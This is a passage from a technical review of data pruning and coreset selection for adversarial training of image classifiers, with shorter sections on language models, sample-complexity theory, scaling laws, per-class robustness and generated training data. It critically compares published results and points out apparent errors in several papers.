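The size of RCS's advantage over random selection is also puzzling. RCS accepts or rejects whole batches of 512 images, and random batches of that size should be rather similar. Batches of 64 give the search much more to choose from, but using them improved robust accuracy by less than 0.3 points. The advantage would be easier to understand if the random subset had stayed fixed while the RCS subset kept changing. However, the paper describes replacing only the selection step, so the random subset would have been redrawn just as often.

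Xu and colleagues also observe that the selected subsets resemble the full dataset more closely than random subsets do, and that the five most frequently selected images have more complex backgrounds than the five least selected. The difference in backgrounds is weak evidence, because random selection would also pick some images more often than others in any run.

Selecting more often helped, as it did with labels. Robust accuracy rose from 35.54% with selection every 50 epochs to 38.17% with selection every 10, while training time rose from 12.2 to 15.6 hours. The accompanying text states that longer intervals increase both training time and accuracy, but this appears to be a mistake.

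One test measured how well the learned representations carry over to new data. The network was trained on CIFAR-100 without labels, and a linear classifier was then trained on attacked images from STL-10, a ten-class photo collection. Under FAB, the attack in AutoAttack that lowered accuracy most, accuracy was 24.60% after ACL on all the images, 22.69% with a random tenth and 25.62% with the tenth that RCS chose, so the RCS subset caused no measurable loss. With DynACL, a stronger variant of ACL that gradually gives the attacked images more weight, accuracy was 0.8 points lower with RCS than with full training.

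### ImageNet-1K

The largest test without labels used a WideResNet-28-10 and 5% of ImageNet-1K, with the images shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels. The table shows AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 after further training, either of a linear classifier on clean images or of the whole network on adversarial examples.

| Training on ImageNet-1K | Hours | CIFAR-10, linear | CIFAR-10, whole network | CIFAR-100, linear | CIFAR-100, whole network |
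|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks, all images | 147.4 | 0.01% | 49.71% | 0.01% | 25.11% |
| ACL, random 5% | 94.3 | 15.89% | 50.12% | 10.50% | 25.46% |
| ACL, RCS 5% | 111.8 | 22.45% | 52.21% | 14.55% | 28.24% |

RCS again beat random selection, but by only 2 to 3 points when the whole network was trained further. Nobody knows how much the pruning reduced robustness, because Xu and colleagues never ran ACL on all of ImageNet-1K. They estimate that a full run would take 650.2 hours on four graphics processors, which would make RCS 5.8 times as fast.

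The paper gives the length of the initial full-data phase as 200 epochs, but that is the whole run and would leave no epochs for the subset. The running times suggest that the phase lasted 20 epochs. Training on all the images for 10% of the epochs and on 5% of them for the rest should take 14.5% of the full training time, which is exactly the share that the random run took.

Their experiments with labels do include a full-data model. After PGD training on ImageNet-1K at the same low resolution, they trained the whole network adversarially on CIFAR-10 and measured accuracy under 20-step PGD. Using all of ImageNet-1K took 341.7 hours and gave 59.68%. RCS with 20% of the images took 121.9 hours and gave 58.13%, while a random 20% took 103.4 hours and gave 56.46%. RCS with 5% took nearly the same time as random selection with 10%, and scored 56.87% against 54.95%. RCS with 20% was therefore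 2.8 times as fast as using the full data and lost 1.6 points of accuracy, and RCS beat random selection by about 2 points in both comparisons.

A further test used a ResNet-50 and photographs at their usual size of 224 × 224 pixels, but it measured only clean accuracy on the new tasks, not robustness. RCS with 20% of the data took 79.8 hours and reached 93.48% with a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, compared with 286.1 hours and 93.53% for full PGD training. A published single-step model reached 90.91%, with a listed training time of 10.4 hours.

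### RCS against gradient matching when labels are available

RCS can also select data for ordinary adversarial training. Xu and colleagues compared it with random selection and with the gradient-matching method of Dolatabadi and colleagues for PGD training of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Their comparison includes results for random subsets, which the earlier work lacks. They measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD.

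| Images kept | Minutes | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 314 | 82.49% | 52.11% |
| 5%, random | 92 | 69.46% | 32.66% |
| 5%, gradient matching | 142 | 78.44% | 49.31% |
| 5%, RCS | 106 | 78.83% | 49.46% |
| 20%, random | 119 | 76.89% | 35.72% |
| 20%, gradient matching | 172 | 80.71% | 50.80% |
| 20%, RCS | 131 | 81.89% | 50.87% |

The two careful methods had nearly equal robust accuracy, though RCS was faster, and both beat random selection by at least 15 points. With TRADES and 20% of the images, the lead was about 7.5 points. At first sight, this is the strongest evidence in the literature that careful selection matters.

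The training schedule makes the result harder to interpret. Each run trained on all the images for 30 of its 120 epochs, and the learning rate first fell at epoch 30. With a 5% subset, the other 90 epochs equal 4.5 full ones, so 87% of the training, excluding selection, used the full dataset. Adversarially trained models tend to be most robust soon after the first learning-rate cut. The carefully selected subsets may mainly have preserved robustness that the model already had or was about to gain, while the random ones let it overfit. A full-data run of 40 epochs would have taken about 105 minutes, the same as RCS with a 5% subset, and could well have reached a similar accuracy.

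When Li and colleagues kept 10% of CIFAR-10 for TRADES training, robust accuracy under PGD fell by 13 to 16 points, compared with 3.5 points for RCS with the same share of images. The long full-data phase would also explain this smaller drop.

Training on 50% of the data with RCS cut single-step training from 25.0 to 12.0 minutes and left AutoAttack accuracy nearly unchanged, at 41.06% compared with 41.04%, but clean accuracy fell by 2.7 points. The experiment didn't compare RCS with a random subset or with a shorter run on the full data.

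### Perceptual attacks

A limit on pixel changes excludes many altered images that look the same to a person, such as a photograph shifted by one pixel, which can change many of its pixel values by a large amount. Perceptual adversarial training instead limits the distance between the original and altered images under LPIPS, which compares a trained network's internal responses to the two images. This is meant to help the model resist kinds of attack not used in training.

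Dolatabadi and colleagues used this training on coresets, fitting a ResNet-50 to 40% of CIFAR-10 and to 50% of ImageNet-12, a 12-class subset of ImageNet. They tested the models against attacks not used in training, including AutoAttack, small spatial distortions (StAdv) and colour changes (ReColor), and against two perceptual attacks similar to the one used in training. The table gives averages for each group.

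| Training | Clean accuracy | Unseen attacks | Perceptual attacks | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all images | 86.02% | 48.04% | 15.32% | 1,683 |
| CIFAR-10, CRAIG 40% | 83.21% | 46.55% | 13.49% | 767 |
| CIFAR-10, GradMatch 40% | 83.14% | 46.11% | 13.74% | 787 |
| ImageNet-12, all images | 91.22% | 53.23% | 23.33% | 5,613 |
| ImageNet-12, CRAIG 50% | 86.99% | 53.05% | 22.56% | 2,817 |
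| ImageNet-12, GradMatch 50% | 87.08% | 53.17% | 20.74% | 2,866 |

The speedups of about 2.2 on CIFAR-10 and 2.0 on ImageNet-12 are close to those for PGD training, including on ImageNet-100.

On ImageNet-12, average robustness to unseen attacks hardly changed, because large changes in opposite directions offset each other. The coreset models were roughly 6 to 8 points less robust than the full-data model under the two versions of AutoAttack, but over 16 points more robust under StAdv. Without StAdv, the average falls by 4 to 5 points, about as much as clean accuracy did. On CIFAR-10, GradMatch also lost about 4 points under each version of AutoAttack, while its results for StAdv and ReColor stayed almost the same.

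It isn't clear why training on fewer images should help so much against spatial distortions. The full-data model's robust accuracy against StAdv was only about 19% on ImageNet-12, compared with 49% on CIFAR-10. This weak baseline may explain the gain better than any benefit of pruning, as was probably the case for PGD training on CIFAR-10.

### Why single-step attacks are harder to use here

For ℓ∞ training on CIFAR-10, single-step attacks were a strong alternative to pruning. They work because FGSM computes the worst ℓ∞ perturbation in one step when the loss is nearly linear. The worst ℓ2 perturbation can likewise be computed in one step, by moving a distance ε along the gradient.

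LPIPS has no such formula. The set of permitted images depends on how another network responds to the original, so the same pixel change may be allowed for one photograph and far too large for another. An attack has to search over several steps while controlling the distance. Improved single-step methods such as GradAlign and N-FGSM don't solve this problem because, as Dolatabadi and colleagues note, they are also built for ℓ∞.

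Contrastive training uses the ℓ∞ limit, so FGSM applies, but it failed when Xu and colleagues tested it. ACL with single-step attacks on all of CIFAR-10 took 21.7 hours and produced a model with 86.70% clean accuracy and no robustness under AutoAttack. DynACL with single-step attacks had 1.02% robust accuracy. RCS with 20% of the images was faster than both. Xu and colleagues used a basic single-step attack for 1,000 epochs, without later techniques for preventing catastrophic overfitting, so a more careful version might still work.

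### Language models

Generating attacks takes up an even larger share of the computation when the model processes text. An image attack can change pixel values by small amounts along a gradient, but a prompt consists of discrete tokens, so a text attack has to search among possible replacements. *SecPO* (2026), which trains language models to resist malicious instructions hidden in their input, gives this as the reason generating attacks is so slow. It says that training a second language model to act as the attacker is almost infeasible outside the largest companies. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) distinguishes the computation needed to generate attacks from that needed to update the model's many parameters, and points out that reducing the second does not reduce the first.

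Perturbing the vectors that represent tokens (embeddings) can speed up the attacks, because gradient steps work there as they do for images. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) builds on this approach with WARDEN, a method that gives harder adversarial examples more weight in the loss. The paper reports substantially fewer successful attacks with about as much computation as its baselines. This reweighting doesn't reduce the number of attacks computed during training.

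Little published work appears to study which prompts, or which image-text pairs, to attack, so it is unclear whether the savings on image classifiers carry over. Under the cost model, if an attack takes 500 passes, attacking half the prompts and dropping the rest saves half the computation, as it does for images. But selection by gradient matching would have to attack every prompt first. In a run of only three epochs, a single selection would use up two thirds of that saving, so a practical method would probably have to score prompts without attacking them.

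## Does the data hunger of robust generalization make pruning costly?

Robust classifiers seem to need more training data than ordinary ones, so removing part of the training set should hurt them more. This concern is strongest when images are removed permanently and much weaker when the subset is reselected during training, because successive selections can cover nearly the whole training set.

### The Gaussian model

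In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) adversarially trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10. The network correctly classified nearly all of the attacked training images but only 47% of the attacked test images. Its accuracy on clean test images was still about 87%, so it was mainly its robustness that failed to generalize. On MNIST, robust test accuracy was about 90%, close to robust training accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues suspected that CIFAR-10 was too small to train a standard network robustly.

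To see whether robustness can need more data in principle, they analysed a simple classification problem. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

$$x\sim\mathcal N(y\theta,\;\sigma^2 I)$$

Here θ is an unknown class mean of length √d, so its coordinates are typically about 1 in size. The noise in each coordinate has standard deviation σ, which may grow with the dimension d, up to a constant times d^{1/4}.

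One labelled example (x, y) is enough for ordinary classification. The learner sets w = yx and classifies each new example by the sign of its inner product with w. Each coordinate of w is mostly noise, but the inner product sums d weak signals, so the error is at most 1% with high probability.

This classifier is easy to attack in high dimensions. After scaling w to length 1, its inner product with a new example has a signal of about √d/σ and noise of size σ. If σ grows as d^{1/4}, so do the signal and the noise. An attacker who shifts every coordinate by ε against the sign of w can change the inner product by up to about ε√d, which grows faster than the signal. Averaging n examples removes some of the noise in w and raises the signal to about √(nd)/σ, as long as n is well below σ². The signal is larger than the attacker's change once n exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d for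 this σ.

Schmidt and colleagues prove that a number of examples proportional to ε²√d is enough. They also prove that no learning algorithm can manage with many fewer. If

$$n\le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt d}{\log d}$$

for a certain constant c, the expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), practically a coin toss. The proof lets the attacker cancel everything that the training examples reveal about θ. With so few examples, the best estimate of each coordinate of θ is smaller than ε. The attacker subtracts the estimate from positive examples and adds it to negative ones, which leaves the learner with no way to tell the classes apart.

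The gap is modest at the size of real images. Suppose σ is 0.65 times d^{1/4}, so that one example gives an ordinary error of about 1%, and ε is 0.25. By the calculation above, a robust error of 1% would take about 6 examples for CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values, and about 20 for photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, which have 150,528. With the constants in the proof, the lower bound doesn't rule out robust learning from a single example at either size. The model shows why robust learning can need more data and why dimension matters, but it can't predict the effect of removing half of CIFAR-10. It also assumes that the noise in each coordinate is independent, whereas neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so the pixel count probably overstates the relevant dimension.

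The gap also depends on the type of data. In a second model by Schmidt and colleagues, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1 and agrees with the class pattern slightly more often than not. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to become robust. But a classifier that first rounds each coordinate to +1 or −1 undoes any perturbation smaller than 1 and needs only a single example. Adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness on MNIST, where images are nearly black and white, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. This may help explain why Kaufmann and colleagues could remove most of MNIST with little loss of robustness but lost accuracy quickly on CIFAR-10.

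### Training on random subsets

Schmidt and colleagues also trained networks on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which is in effect static random pruning. Each subset had equal numbers of images from each class, and larger subsets contained the smaller ones. For each subset size, they measured robust accuracy under 20-step PGD and kept the best result across several perturbation limits and model sizes.

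On all three datasets, reaching a given robust accuracy took many more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. SVHN is the most informative case because its full collection has more than 600,000 training images. Clean accuracy stopped improving well before robust accuracy did, so over a range of subset sizes, extra images helped only robustness. Someone who tested only clean accuracy in that range would wrongly conclude that the extra images were redundant.

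Dolatabadi and colleagues' results on the smaller version of SVHN partly agree. With 30% of the images, a ResNet-18 lost robust accuracy but no clean accuracy, although a WideResNet lost neither.

However, needing more images to reach a given accuracy need not mean losing more accuracy when some are removed, because that loss depends on how steeply accuracy is still rising at the full dataset size. On CIFAR-10, both clean and robust accuracy still seem to be rising at that size. In experiments by Dolatabadi et al. and Li et al., training a ResNet-18 with TRADES on only part of the dataset lowered clean and robust accuracy by similar amounts. Robustness may therefore need more data overall without being much more sensitive to pruning at this size.

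### Theory that finds no extra cost

*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. In PAC learning, the number of examples needed is the number that guarantees a low error with high probability, whatever distribution the data come from.

The result doesn't contradict the Gaussian model. In the worst case, ordinary learning of a linear classifier in d dimensions already takes a number of examples proportional to d. The Gaussian problem is unusually easy for ordinary learning, which needs only one example. Robust learning needs about √d examples, which is still below the worst case for ordinary learning. Real image datasets are probably also much easier than the worst case, so robust learning could still need more data than ordinary learning on them.

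*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion, that robust learning can need arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning. Its result is for a learner that minimizes average loss on attacked training examples, while the PAC result is for the best possible learner, which may use a different procedure. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement. Adversarial training minimizes loss on attacked training examples, so the reassuring PAC result may not apply to it. The monograph also shows that robust learning can need only as many examples as ordinary learning if the model is allowed to fail on a tiny proportion of perturbations.

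In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019) split the robust error into an accuracy part, which needs labels, and a stability part, which measures whether a perturbation changes the model's output. A learner can check stability on any image, labelled or not. They show that robust generalization can be almost as easy as ordinary generalization when there is enough unlabelled data. If most of the extra demand for data comes from stability, keeping unselected images in training without attacking them won't meet it, because the model learns stability from attacked images. This fits the loss of robustness that Dolatabadi and colleagues saw when they added the clean half of CIFAR-10 to an attacked half.

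### When more data can hurt

*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) identifies settings where adding training data increases an adversarially trained model's loss on clean test data. The results therefore concern clean generalization, not robust accuracy.

Their main analysis uses the same kind of Gaussian data with a linear loss, −y⟨w, x⟩, and limits the size of each weight to W. If μ is the class mean in a coordinate, the outcome depends on how ε compares with μ:

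- When ε is well below μ in every coordinate, each extra example lowers the test loss.
- When ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises for a while and then falls again. The middle stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. This result assumes that the ratio of signal to noise is the same in every coordinate.
- When ε is at least as large as μ in every coordinate, extra data eventually raises the loss and never lowers it again.

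The derivation appears to contain an error that affects the second case. Let u be the average of yx in one coordinate over the training set. The attacked training loss for a weight w is then ε|w| − uw. If |u| is below ε, this loss is positive for every nonzero weight, so the best weight is zero. Min and colleagues instead use a formula that gives the weight its full size W and the opposite sign to u.

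The table shows the average weight, as a share of W, for the two versions in one dimension with μ = 1 and σ = 2. A larger positive weight means a lower clean test loss.

| Training examples | ε = 0.9, published formula | ε = 0.9, zero weight | ε = 1.1, published formula | ε = 1.1, zero weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31% | 35% | 28% | 33% |
| 2 | 36% | 44% | 29% | 40% |
| 20 | 20% | 59% | −15% | 41% |
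| 100 | 38% | 69% | −38% | 31% |
| 400 | 68% | 84% | −68% | 16% |

With the zero weight, the temporary decline at ε = 0.9 disappears, and more data helps whenever ε is below μ. More data still hurts when ε exceeds μ, but less severely, because the classifier gradually stops using the coordinate instead of becoming increasingly wrong, as it does under the published formula. This makes sense because an attacker who can shift every example by more than μ can move each class mean past the other.

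Min and colleagues also ran experiments that don't rely on this formula. They simulated one-dimensional Gaussian data with μ = σ = 1 and counted classification errors instead of using the linear loss. More data helped for ε up to about 0.5, first hurt and then helped for ε between 0.7 and 1.0, and hurt at higher values. For a support vector machine, a classifier that seeks a wide margin between classes, more data raised the test loss at ε = 0.7, although the class means were still 1 in each coordinate.

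Min and colleagues also constructed a two-dimensional example that shows the mechanism. Positive points lie a distance μ above a horizontal axis, and negative points lie directly opposite, μ below. To protect a positive training point, the classifier must move its boundary to ε − μ below the axis. Once ε exceeds 2μ, the boundary passes the opposite negative point, and the classifier mislabels it. Each new training point can therefore cause an error at the point opposite. They call this model highly simplified and unlikely to suit real problems.

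Training on most images probably doesn't meet these conditions. Deep networks use much more than average pixel values, and in practice their robustness continues to improve with training sets far larger than CIFAR-10. A linear classifier on raw pixels, however, could get worse with more data, because the average cat and the average dog may well differ by less than 8/255 at many pixels.

The conditions may hold for a minority of images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) judged 727 of the 2,629 attacked CIFAR-10 test images that their best model misclassified, or 7% of the whole test set, invalid because the attack had hidden the original object or created a convincing image of another class. The judges were three members of the research team and GPT-4, so the proportion is approximate. In preliminary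 tests, attacks during training also produced such images. Training a model to keep the original label on an invalid image resembles the case where ε is too large for the data, which is another reason why removing certain hard images could help, as Dong and colleagues found. The benefit may reverse on much larger datasets, since Maroto and Frossard (2024) found in *PUMA* that removing difficult images eventually lowered robustness.

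### Distinct images and images processed per epoch

The sample-size theorems concern the number of distinct examples drawn independently from the data distribution. The compute needed for adversarial training depends on the number of images attacked in each epoch, including repeats. Static pruning reduces both numbers. Reselecting the subset during training always reduces the number of images per epoch, but its effect on the number of distinct images depends on how much the successive subsets overlap.

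Suppose a training set has 50,000 images, and the procedure selects a subset of 15,000 (30%) ten times over 100 epochs. If every selection is independent and random, an image has a 2.8% chance (0.7¹⁰) of never being selected, so the model trains on about 48,600 distinct images. If the selector picks the same images every time, the model trains on 15,000. Both runs process 1.5 million images, counting repeats, compared with 5 million in full training.

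A real selector probably lies between these extremes. The table shows what happens if it always keeps a fixed core and draws the rest of each subset at random from the other images.

| Fixed core | Overlap between successive subsets | Distinct images used | Effective number of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 48,600 | 40,500 |
| Half of the subset | 59% | 43,900 | 23,800 |
| 80% of the subset | 82% | 33,300 | 18,000 |
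| The whole subset | 100% | 15,000 | 15,000 |

The last column uses a measure from survey sampling. If vᵢ is the number of epochs in which the model trains on image i, the effective number is

$$\frac{\left(\sum_i v_i\right)^2}{\sum_i v_i^2}$$

The effective number of images equals the number of distinct images when the model uses them all equally often, and is lower when some are used more often than others. When half of each subset is a fixed core, the model still trains on 88% of the dataset at some point. But the core images appear in all 100 epochs and the others in only about 18 on average, so the effective number is less than half the size of the dataset.

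Counting distinct images can be misleading when there is a warm start. After one epoch on the full set, the count reaches 50,000 for every design, including static pruning. Kaufmann and colleagues trained on all the images for two epochs before pruning and still lost robust accuracy. The effective number handles this better, but it doesn't account for how long ago the model last trained on each image, which matters because networks can forget.

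Li and colleagues refreshed a 30% subset much like the one in this example, but they don't report how much the successive subsets overlapped. Their comparison of four selections with nine gives only indirect evidence. With independent random subsets, going from four selections to nine would increase the number of distinct images from about 38,000 to 48,000. The higher AutoAttack accuracy they found with nine selections could come from a greater variety of images or from keeping each subset better matched to the current model. Reporting the overlap would take almost no extra work, since the program already has the list of selected images. Comparing the results with those from a random subset refreshed at the same times would then help separate the two explanations.

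If the number of distinct images matters most, robust training's need for data is a reason to refresh the subset rather than keep it fixed, but it is an equally good reason to train on the full dataset for fewer epochs. Training on all 50,000 images for 30 epochs also processes 1.5 million images, with an effective number of 50,000. This explanation is consistent with the earlier CIFAR-10 comparison, in which halving the epochs preserved far more robustness than selecting half the images.

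### What scaling laws imply

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss changes with the number of parameters N and the number of training images D. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted such laws for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters and 5 million to 100 million generated images. When the generated images are of perfect quality, one of their laws reduces to

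$$L(N,D)=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E$$

where A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants. The first term falls as the model grows, the second falls as the dataset grows, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. In this law, lower-quality images raise B and E. The loss is the TRADES loss, so it mixes clean and robust performance.

Minimizing this loss for a fixed amount of computation gives the best combination of model size and dataset size. With good generated images, both should grow at about the same rate. In the version above, the best dataset size grows as computation to the power 0.52 and the best model size to the power 0.48. If computation is halved, it is therefore better to reduce both to about 70% than to keep the same model and halve the data. In another fit, for the lowest-quality images, the exponents are 0.73 for model size and 0.27 for data, so the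 best model size grows much faster than the best dataset size.

They tested this advice against the previous record holder, a WideResNet with 267 million parameters. With the same training computation, a network of 79 million parameters trained on more images reached 71.59% AutoAttack accuracy, about one percentage point higher. Their best model used a larger budget and 500 million training samples to reach 73.71%. The laws also suggest that a model half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss. For researchers who use a large network, shrinking it may be a better way to save time than removing images.

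The laws don't predict how much robustness CIFAR-10 training loses when half of its 50,000 images are removed. Bartoldson and colleagues used nearly every generated image only once, so the number of distinct images was practically the same as the number processed. Training on CIFAR-10 itself repeats every image many times, so extra epochs add computation but no new images. Even Bartoldson and colleagues' smallest dataset, at 5 million images, has as many images as a model processes in 100 epochs of CIFAR-10. The number of generated images needed may also depend on which ones researchers choose. Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, report nearly the same robust accuracy with 5 to 10 times less extra data.

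Later work on scale has focused more on model size and computation. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compares existing image models and finds that attack success falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. Its attacks include random perturbations, masks and image corruptions, which are much weaker than a search for the worst perturbation. The models also differ in how they were trained, so the comparison can't isolate the value of more data.

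*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measures the computation needed to make language-model classifiers robust. The target is an attack success rate of at most 10%, with accuracy before the attack within 2 points of its starting value. This computation, including the search for attacks, grows roughly as N^{0.60}, where N is model size. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much computation, but each pass through it takes about ten times as much, so it needs only about 40% as many passes. This agrees with earlier work that the paper cites, in which larger models needed fewer adversarial examples. If image classifiers behaved similarly, a large model might tolerate a smaller subset better, but these experiments began with pretrained language models and didn't test pruning. Training with a weaker attack that uses random tokens wasn't an effective way to save computation,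 because no model of any size then reached the target.

Extra computation at inference may replace some training computation. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that relatively little of it makes vision-language models much more robust. The gains depend on training that already enables the model to follow security instructions under attack, and they don't show that such a model could have been as robust with less training data.

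### Which classes lose robustness?

An average can hide a large loss in one class. With ten equally common classes, a 20-point drop on cats alone lowers average robust accuracy by only 2 points. That is a smaller drop than Dolatabadi and colleagues found when they trained TRADES on half of CIFAR-10.

Even on the full dataset, adversarial training produces uneven results across classes. Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, found that cats were much more vulnerable than other CIFAR-10 classes, even though every class had the same number of training images. *GF-Score* (2026) cites a gap of over 30 points in robust accuracy between classes. *To be Robust or to be Fair* (2020) reports that adversarial training raises clean error much more on cats and dogs than on cars and ships, and improves their robustness less. Cars, the best class, had a clean error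 of 6.1% and a robust error of 34.3% under PGD.

No published work appears to measure robust accuracy by class after pruning. The closest evidence comes from *Imbalanced Adversarial Training with Reweighting* (2021), which trained a ResNet-18 on versions of CIFAR-10 with far fewer images in some classes. The rare classes had very low robust accuracy, and the gap between them and the common classes was larger than in ordinary training. A pruning rule that ranks all images together could accidentally create the same problem. If it removes the hardest images, it will probably remove many more cats than cars.

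Pruning cat images could also make other classes less robust. In Losch and colleagues' single-class experiments, training with attacks on only the cat images protected the other nine classes much better than training with attacks on only the car images.

Equal quotas would at least stop a selector from nearly eliminating a class. *DRoP* (2024) shows that, in ordinary training, a pruning method can have excellent average accuracy and still fail badly on the worst class. It uses the model's errors to set a quota for each class, so that difficult classes keep more images, and selects at random within each class. This gave better worst-class accuracy than more elaborate rules. The effect in adversarial training is harder to predict, because a larger quota for a difficult class such as cats would also keep more of the ambiguous images that seem to cause robust overfitting.

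## Can very large generated training sets be pruned without loss?

The most robust CIFAR-10 classifiers train on millions of images from a generative model as well as on CIFAR-10 itself. Some generated pools hold more than a thousand times as many images as the original training set. Experiments suggest that much of such a pool can be removed with little loss of robust accuracy, at least when training is fairly short. But a smaller pool doesn't shorten training by itself, because these runs use a fixed number of images per epoch.

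### Why leading models train on generated images

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. Researchers had already used such images for adversarial training, but *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) established the recipe that leading models now follow. It kept the earlier training pipeline almost unchanged, with TRADES as the loss, and switched to a newer diffusion model, EDM. A WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million EDM images reached 70.69% AutoAttack accuracy on CIFAR-10, 4.6 points above the previous best result without outside data. EDM was trained only on CIFAR-10, so the gain didn't come from new photographs.

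The extra generated images help mainly by preventing robust overfitting, which fits the theory that robust learning needs more data. Without them, a WideResNet-28-10 peaked at 54.4% AutoAttack accuracy and fell to 45.3% by the end of a 400-epoch run. With 1 million of them, it finished at 63.5%, and stopping early gave no benefit.

Better images can also replace many more worse ones. An earlier WideResNet-28-10 had reached 63.38% robust accuracy with 100 million images from an older diffusion model and 2,000 epochs of training. Wang and colleagues reached 63.35% with 1 million EDM images and 400 epochs. No pruning method discussed here saves nearly as much. When Wang and colleagues cut EDM's denoising steps from 20 to 5, the images were clearly further from the real distribution by the standard measure, and robust accuracy fell to 57.8%.

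Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still describe the recipe as the state-of-the-art framework. They add a loss term that pulls the classifier's internal features towards those of the diffusion model. With a vision transformer and 50 million generated images, this term raised AutoAttack accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03%, still below the 73.71% that Bartoldson and colleagues reached in 2024 with a larger budget. On ImageNet, with the smaller limit of 4/255, adding 4 million generated images raised one network's robust accuracy from 49.4% to 54.3%, and the new term raised it further to 56.4%.

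These results require a lot of computation. A run of 2,000 epochs with 50,000 images each attacks 100 million images, 20 times as many as 100 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the networks are much larger than a ResNet-18. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that even with unlimited CIFAR-10 data, matching human performance would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 GPUs.

### A smaller pool is not a shorter run

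In the recipe, an epoch means 50,000 images however many the pool contains. With 1 million generated images, each epoch draws 15,000 from CIFAR-10 and 35,000 from the pool. Training time therefore depends on the number of epochs and attack steps, and the pool size P only determines how often each generated image returns. Over E epochs, the average number of uses is

$$\frac{35{,}000\,E}{P}$$

A 400-epoch run draws 14 million generated images in total. The table combines this calculation with Wang and colleagues' results for a WideResNet-28-10. All the runs are the same length and process the same number of images.

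| Generated pool | Average uses per generated image | AutoAttack, best epoch | AutoAttack, last epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 280 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 70 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 500,000 | 28 | 62.76% | 62.77% |
| 1 million | 14 | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 2.8 | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 0.28 | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Cutting the pool from 50 million images to 1 million lowered robust accuracy by about one point. It saved storage but no training time. Training was long enough to use at most 14 million of the 50 million images, so most of them could not have affected the result.

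Wang and colleagues had already pruned the pool of 1 million images from 5 million that they generated. They scored the images with an ordinary classifier and kept the highest-scoring fifth of each class. Training on this subset gave a result about 0.7 points lower than training on all 5 million. They didn't test a random fifth, so the effect of the scoring is unknown.

A large pool of images helps more in longer training runs. With 20 million images, robust accuracy rose from 63.7% at 400 epochs to 65.7% at 800 and 67.3% at 2,400. With 1 million images, it reached only 64.0% at 800 epochs. The gap between the two pools grew from about 0.3 points at 400 epochs to 1.7 at 800, although the batch sizes and the mix of original and generated images also differed. Pruning that barely lowers accuracy in a short run may therefore lower it substantially in a long one.

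Shortening the training run saves time, and this can be done without pruning the pool. With 1 million images, Huang and colleagues' extra loss term gave 64.09% after 400 epochs, slightly more than the plain recipe gave after 800. Computing the diffusion model's features offsets some of the time saved.

### Why dropping easy examples fails under attack

Maroto and Frossard wanted to know which images a large pool could lose. They began with a perceptron, a linear classifier simple enough to make the true boundary known. Each input x has K = 200 independent, normally distributed coordinates, and a "teacher" with weights θₜ gives it the label

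$$y=\mathrm{sign}(\theta_t\cdot x)$$

A "student" perceptron is trained to recover the teacher's weights from αK labelled inputs. The true margin of an input is its distance from the teacher's boundary.

Without attacks or pruning, the student's error falls roughly in proportion to 1/α, so doubling the data halves the error. Sorscher and colleagues had shown that the error instead falls exponentially if data is plentiful and the student trains only on inputs close to the boundary. Distant inputs add little, because almost any reasonable student would classify them correctly. When data is scarce (α below about 2), dropping the inputs closest to the boundary works better, since a few of them can mislead the student.

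Maroto and Frossard repeated the experiment with single-step attacks on the student. Very small attacks (ε = 0.001) reduced the student's error by 3 to 4%. At ε = 0.01, pruning the high-margin inputs began to do worse than not pruning, and the gap grew with the amount of data and the share removed.

The attacks pushed some low-margin inputs across the teacher's boundary without changing their labels. The teacher in this set-up uses only the first coordinate, so an attack can move an input across the boundary only if that coordinate is within 0.01 of zero, which is true of 0.8% of inputs. If pruning keeps the tenth of the inputs closest to the boundary, these cases make up 8% of the remaining data, so the label noise is ten times higher than before.

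Dropping the low-margin inputs instead avoids the wrong labels but discards the most informative data. It did no better than training on everything when attacks were strong and data was plentiful. In this model, the exponential improvement returned when Maroto and Frossard removed both the high-margin inputs and every input with a margin below ε.

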